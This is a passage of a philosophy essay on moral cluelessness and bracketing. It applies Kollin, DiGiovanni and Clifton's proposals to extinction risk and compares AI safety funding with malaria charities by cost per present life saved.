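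Kollin and colleagues use a case like this one to choose between the two versions. A coin's probability of landing heads is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. The first option gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and also gives 10 to Ben if the coin lands heads or to Cara if it lands tails. The second option gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to Cara on heads or to Ben on tails. However the coin lands, the first option produces a total of 11 and the second a total of 20. But Ben's expected gain is larger under the first option only if the probability of heads is above two thirds, and which option is better for Cara also depends on that unknown probability. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops them both, considers only Ann, and recommends the first option, despite its lower total.

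For this reason Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version. The comparison is determinate for all three people together, so nobody is left out and the second option ranks higher. Top-down bracketing always agrees with the comparison of totals when that comparison is determinate. One could try to save the bottom-up version by using it only when the totals are indeterminate, but they reply that adding a fourth person with very uncertain prospects would make the totals indeterminate. The rule would then again rank the options by Ann's interests alone, although Ben and Cara together clearly do better with the second option.

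The top-down version can also give odd results. Suppose Dan, like Ann, gets 1 from the first option and nothing from the second. Top-down bracketing ranks the first option higher for the pair Ann and Ben and for the pair Cara and Dan, but it ranks the second option higher for all four together. This happens because Ben and Cara together provide a strong reason that neither provides alone.

In a 2026 essay for the EA Forum's Cluelessness Critiques Week, a writer using the name Impartial Partially defended the bottom-up version, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, not from totals. Ann would object to the second option, while Ben and Cara have no settled objection to either, so on this view an altruist should do what Ann wants. One of the contest's judges doubted that this follows, because the result depends on how one identifies people. If we call whoever would receive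 20 under the second option "Twiggy", then the first option is certain to be worse for Twiggy.

A commenter raised a more troubling case. Someone can enjoy a snack today by an act that leaves broken glass in the ground, where it will probably injure somebody in a hundred years. The act also changes the chance of a lasting dictatorship, in an unknown direction. Because the dictatorship could affect the future victim, we can't tell whether the act leaves her better or worse off overall, so bracketing sets her aside. The person eating the snack will be dead by then, so their enjoyment still counts and bracketing recommends the act. The essay's author replies that there are other moral reasons not to leave glass where it will cut people, and is open to applying bracketing to moments of people's lives instead of whole lives, so that the moment of injury would count.

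### Rankings that run in a circle

Both versions can rank three options in a circle. The coin in this example again has an unknown bias.

| Option | Ann, either way | Ben, if heads | Ben, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| K | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| L | 0 | 10 | 20 |

J ranks above K because Ben drops out of the comparison and Ann does better with J. K ranks above L for the same reason. But Ben does better with L than with J however the coin lands, and he gains more than Ann loses, so L ranks above J.

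Some philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out cycles. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can read the ranking as a guide to choice rather than a claim about which outcome is better. Because every option ranks below another, maximality would also forbid all three. Kollin and colleagues suggest a more lenient rule, on which an option is impermissible only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule permits all three options.

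A circular ranking could also lead someone to give up value for nothing. Suppose she has J and can swap it for a slightly worse version of J. If she declines, she can swap J for K, and if she declines that, for L. Reasoning backwards, she expects that she would take L at the last step, and so would take K at the step before. Her first choice is therefore between the worse version of J and K. The worse version still ranks above K, because Ann does better with it, so the chooser accepts it even though she could have kept J.

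Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first excluding any plan that goes against a determinate comparison of totals. This excludes keeping J to the end, because L has a higher total on every function, and taking the worse J, for the same reason. She can still plan to take K or to hold out for L, and bracketing favours K because Ann does better with it. The drawback is that she turns down the worse J for K, which ranks below it. They accept this because they always meant determinate totals to come first. They are less happy with how their rule handles information that would change which beneficiaries drop out, which is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to study the long-term future before acting.

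The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a deeper objection. If a comparison is indeterminate for someone, the reasons she provides on the two sides are not evenly balanced, so a small reason elsewhere need not decide the matter. This is the same insensitivity to sweetening that kept present lives from settling the question. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes a particular way of weighing reasons, and that on bottom-up bracketing such a person provides no reason either way. Their position is consistent, but it mostly restates the proposal. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, also has doubts. He still cares about the effects he sets aside, and he finds a bracketed verdict less morally urgent than one reached when the other effects truly cancel out.

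### Bracketing and extinction

In the standard case, bracketing seems at first to favor reducing extinction risk. If the whole long-term future counts as a single beneficiary, bracketing sets it aside, because survival is good on some credence functions and bad on others. That leaves the eight billion people alive today, for whom lowering the risk is better and raising it is worse, so bracketing also avoids the conclusion that raising the risk is permissible.

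The result changes if the beneficiaries are individual people. Some happy people would exist only in a good future, and some miserable people would exist only in a bad one. If never existing counts as zero, then on every function reducing the risk is better for the happy group, by 0.4*dV* to 0.7*dV*, and worse for the miserable group, by 0.3*dV* to 0.6*dV*, so bracketing sets neither group aside. Reducing the risk is better for present people and the happy group combined, but worse for present people and the miserable group combined, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking. Bottom-up bracketing adds up the effects on all three groups, which gives the original indeterminate total.

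Clifton, another of the paper's authors, has pointed out this kind of problem. Small changes today affect who is conceived later, so nearly any act will lead to some people existing who otherwise wouldn't. *Impartial Partially* discusses a similar case, in which an act saves one person from malaria but may lead to another person's miserable existence, and accepts that either choice is permissible.

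Comparing outcomes by region of space and time avoids the difficulty. A distant region could contain happy minds or miserable ones, so the comparison for that region is indeterminate. Present lives can outweigh a few such regions, worth up to 40 billion lives, but not all of them, and every largest group favours reducing the risk. Clifton thinks regions are much more likely than people to yield guidance, but he admits that a region of space doesn't seem to matter morally. Regions are therefore harder to justify than people as the unit of comparison, even though they give a verdict on extinction.

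Even near-term effects can conflict. In Clifton's example, a campaign against eating meat spares farmed animals but may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. He can judge the effect on each group but not the combined effect, so bracketing gives no verdict. Extinction would kill everyone alive, but it would also prevent the birth of tens of billions of factory-farmed animals a year. Someone who is sure that those animals' lives are bad, but has no idea how to weigh them against human lives, faces a similar conflict.

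Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work, because people are generally less clueless about the near future. But this conclusion is about when effects occur, and doesn't exclude any cause area. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, preventing that is a near-term benefit to people alive today.

### AI safety for the sake of people now alive

Suppose $1 billion of work on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* reports that in 2025 GiveWell put the cost of saving a life through its four top charities at $3,500 to $5,500. At those costs, $1 billion saves between about 180,000 and 290,000 lives. At either cost, the AI safety work saves more lives in expectation if it lowers the risk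 by more than about 0.0036 percentage points.

The price per life saved for top charities may be too low to apply to such a large sum. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the grantmaker's earlier commitments, slightly more than $1 billion over a decade, saved over 100,000 lives by GiveWell's estimates. That is roughly $10,000 per life. However, this figure and the price for top charities cover different things. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, 71% of the money it directed that year went to programmes outside its top charities, and some programmes aim at benefits other than saving lives.

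The AI figure is much less certain. It assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of that chance, a cut of 0.01 percentage points. With the 0.1% chance that Greaves and MacAskill consider highly conservative, the same spending saves 80,000 present lives at $12,500 each, and the malaria charities do better. With a 10% chance, the cost falls to $125 per life. So present lives alone can justify AI safety work, but whether they do depends on the chance that AI causes extinction, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of ten or more.

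It also depends on knowing that the money lowers the risk at all. The next table assumes that we can ignore the long-run effects of both kinds of spending.

| Reduction in risk from $1 billion (percentage points) | Present lives saved | Better than doing nothing? | Bracketed choice between AI safety and malaria charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | 400,000 to 1.6 million | yes | AI safety |
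| 0.001 to 0.02 | 80,000 to 1.6 million | yes | no ranking |
| −0.005 to 0.02 | 400,000 lost to 1.6 million saved | indeterminate | malaria charities |

In the second row, children who would receive bednets do better with the malaria charities and everyone else does better with AI safety, but it is unclear which group gains more. In the third row, AI safety work might raise the risk, so the comparison is indeterminate for everyone except those children, and their interests settle the choice in favor of the malaria charities. A slight possibility of backfiring can therefore count heavily against AI safety, however large the likely benefit. To avoid the third row, a donor needs evidence about the work's effects, which is easier to get for narrow technical projects than for efforts to prevent an AI takeover.

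The sum counts each person as one life, so it ignores when people would die. Someone who would otherwise die at 80 loses little if extinction comes when she is 78, while a child saved from malaria may gain sixty years. The argument is strongest if the danger is close. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* adds that some survivors might enjoy extremely long and happy lives, which would raise the value of preventing extinction, and that goods besides welfare may depend on preventing it. It also mentions that people who reject the view that death is bad because of the life it takes away may give the benefit less weight.

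Governments have a stronger version of the argument, because they spend far more than charities do to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, which considers what citizens would pay for their own safety, already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the longtermist argument, which implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifice from the present generation.

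Shulman has calculated elsewhere that if the risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, the US government could justify spending up to $2.2 trillion to reduce it by one hundredth of its size, counting only American lives, or about $4 million per life saved. On the same basis, the $1 billion in the example would save 33,000 Americans at about $30,000 each, so it would be worth spending even if it achieved less than a hundredth as much. A government can therefore be much less sure than a charitable donor about the size of the effect, but it still needs reason to believe that its spending lowers the risk rather than raises it.

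### Reasons that don't come from adding up future value

An agency that inspects dams has a duty to protect the people who live downstream, and a company that builds a system that might kill people owes them precautions. Neither duty depends on whether the far future will be good. The duty to take precautions goes further than the ban on causing extinction, since it requires the company to look for dangers and spend money on reducing them. It falls mainly on those who create the risk and on the governments that oversee them. A private donor who had no part in creating the risk has only the weaker duty to help people in danger, and many people are in danger from other causes.

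Present people also have projects that would end with humanity. Someone compiling a dictionary of a dying language, or working on a disease that will take a century to cure, wants others to carry on. Members of a religion or culture often feel that they hold it in trust for their successors. These reasons to want humanity to survive don't depend on how many happy people there would be. They seem most convincing for the next few generations, which will inherit the projects in a recognisable form. They are also easier to accept when the value of the future is unclear than when it is clearly bad, because it is hard to see how continuing these projects could justify long-lasting misery.

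People who will live later may have complaints of their own. In a second essay from the EA Forum's week of critiques, IsaacD bases a response to cluelessness on these complaints. IsaacD distinguishes a claim, which rests on how a being fares, from impersonal value, which is the good of bringing a happy being into existence. On this view, no amount of impersonal value can weigh against a claim, a principle IsaacD calls cross-category irrelevance.

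The distinction rests on a view about creating people. If someone creates a person, she must make sure that person's life is worth living, but she can also meet this requirement by creating nobody. The essay also borrows the idea that some considerations are too weak to count against others, as when no number of headaches outweighs a death. Suppose a government can cut carbon emissions sharply, or let them rise and spend the savings on creating a vast number of happy digital minds. Rising emissions would gravely harm the people who live through the warming, and those people have a claim even though a different policy would have led to different people being born. The happy minds have no claim to be created, so the government should cut emissions.

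On this view, if everybody freely chose to have no children and humanity died out peacefully, nobody would be wronged. A violent extinction would wrong everyone it killed. That seems to give a clear reason to prevent an AI catastrophe. But as on any view that counts future misery and not the creation of happy people, the long-term future can then count only against survival. If one adds up all the claims, with 10^16 lives at stake, lowering the risk by *d* is worth

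***d*[8 × 10^9 − (1 − *q*) × 10^16]**

For every *q* from 0.4 to 0.7, this is between −3 × 10^15 and −6 × 10^15 lives before multiplying by *d*. A ban on counting impersonal value would therefore change the comparison from indeterminate to decisively against survival.

The essay avoids this by limiting the duty to foreseeable harm that comes about through mechanisms people understand. The duty gives no verdict on anything more speculative. According to the essay, deaths from misaligned AI might soon meet that standard, though it must still be shown that any particular project lowers the risk. The misery of unknown minds in the distant future presumably doesn't meet it. But then the case for preventing extinction depends mainly on a rule about evidence, much as bracketing does, and much less on the distinction between claims and impersonal value.

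### Letting other moral views decide

Few people are certain that only consequences matter. DiGiovanni has proposed metanormative bracketing as a way to use this uncertainty when consequentialism gives no ranking. It applies the top-down method to moral views instead of beneficiaries. For him, a view combines a moral theory with principles about what to believe and how to choose.

His example is someone who wonders whether to kick a puppy. An outraged onlooker might respond by working harder at a job in AI safety, with unknowable effects on the far future, so an impartial consequentialist with imprecise credences can't say that kicking the puppy is worse than not kicking it. Someone who also gives some weight to her conscience would like that to be enough to rule out the kick. But if she averages the two views, the enormous uncertainty in the consequentialist view can swamp the weight she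 gives to her conscience.

The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose she scales each view so that the largest value at stake counts as 1. Reducing the risk is then worth −0.5 to 1 on the consequentialist view, and 1 on a view that includes a duty to protect living people. If she gives the consequentialist view a weight of 80%, the average runs from −0.2 to 1, so it is still indeterminate. Metanormative bracketing uses the largest sets of views that give a verdict when she combines them. Here the only such set contains just the view that includes the duty to protect people, so she should reduce the risk.

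With more than two options, DiGiovanni first rules out any option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Where the views allow it, he then scores each remaining option by how far it wins or loses against the others. A large advantage in one comparison can then outweigh a small disadvantage in another, which a simple tie-breaking rule would not allow.

A common objection is that the result can depend on how one divides up the views. In an example that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer must either report a dangerous flaw to her managers or leak it to the press. Both options are permissible if she divides her moral outlook into two views, but only one is permissible if she splits each of those views in half. In an EA Forum essay, Ameenah would accept a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate division. This test still rules out kicking the puppy,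 but Ameenah argues that it removes the support for near-term causes.

It is also unclear why the method should bracket moral views rather than something else. A commenter imagines two donors who agree about everything, except that one has divided her outlook into more specific views. The method could give them different advice. DiGiovanni defends his choice by saying that moral uncertainty is uncertainty between views, but agrees that some suspicion is reasonable.

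The hardest problem is that some views include a precise credence about the future. These views do give a verdict, so the method keeps them, and they imply that vastly more is at stake than a duty to people now alive does. DiGiovanni replies that when comparing views, one has to consider how good the reasons behind the numbers are, as well as how many lives each view counts. He thinks the reasons for precise credences about the far future are poor, and he tentatively concludes that the method favours near-term causes when someone is choosing a career. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed advice, he thinks one should give the advice that longtermist views recommend, since one would give up little by doing so.

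However, longtermist views may disagree about extinction. A view with a credence of 0.55 in a good future favours reducing the risk exactly as much as one with a credence of 0.45 opposes it. If someone gives the two views equal weight, they cancel out, and her duty to people now alive determines what she should do. But if she compares views by counting lives, giving one of them even slightly more weight is enough for that view to determine what she should do instead.
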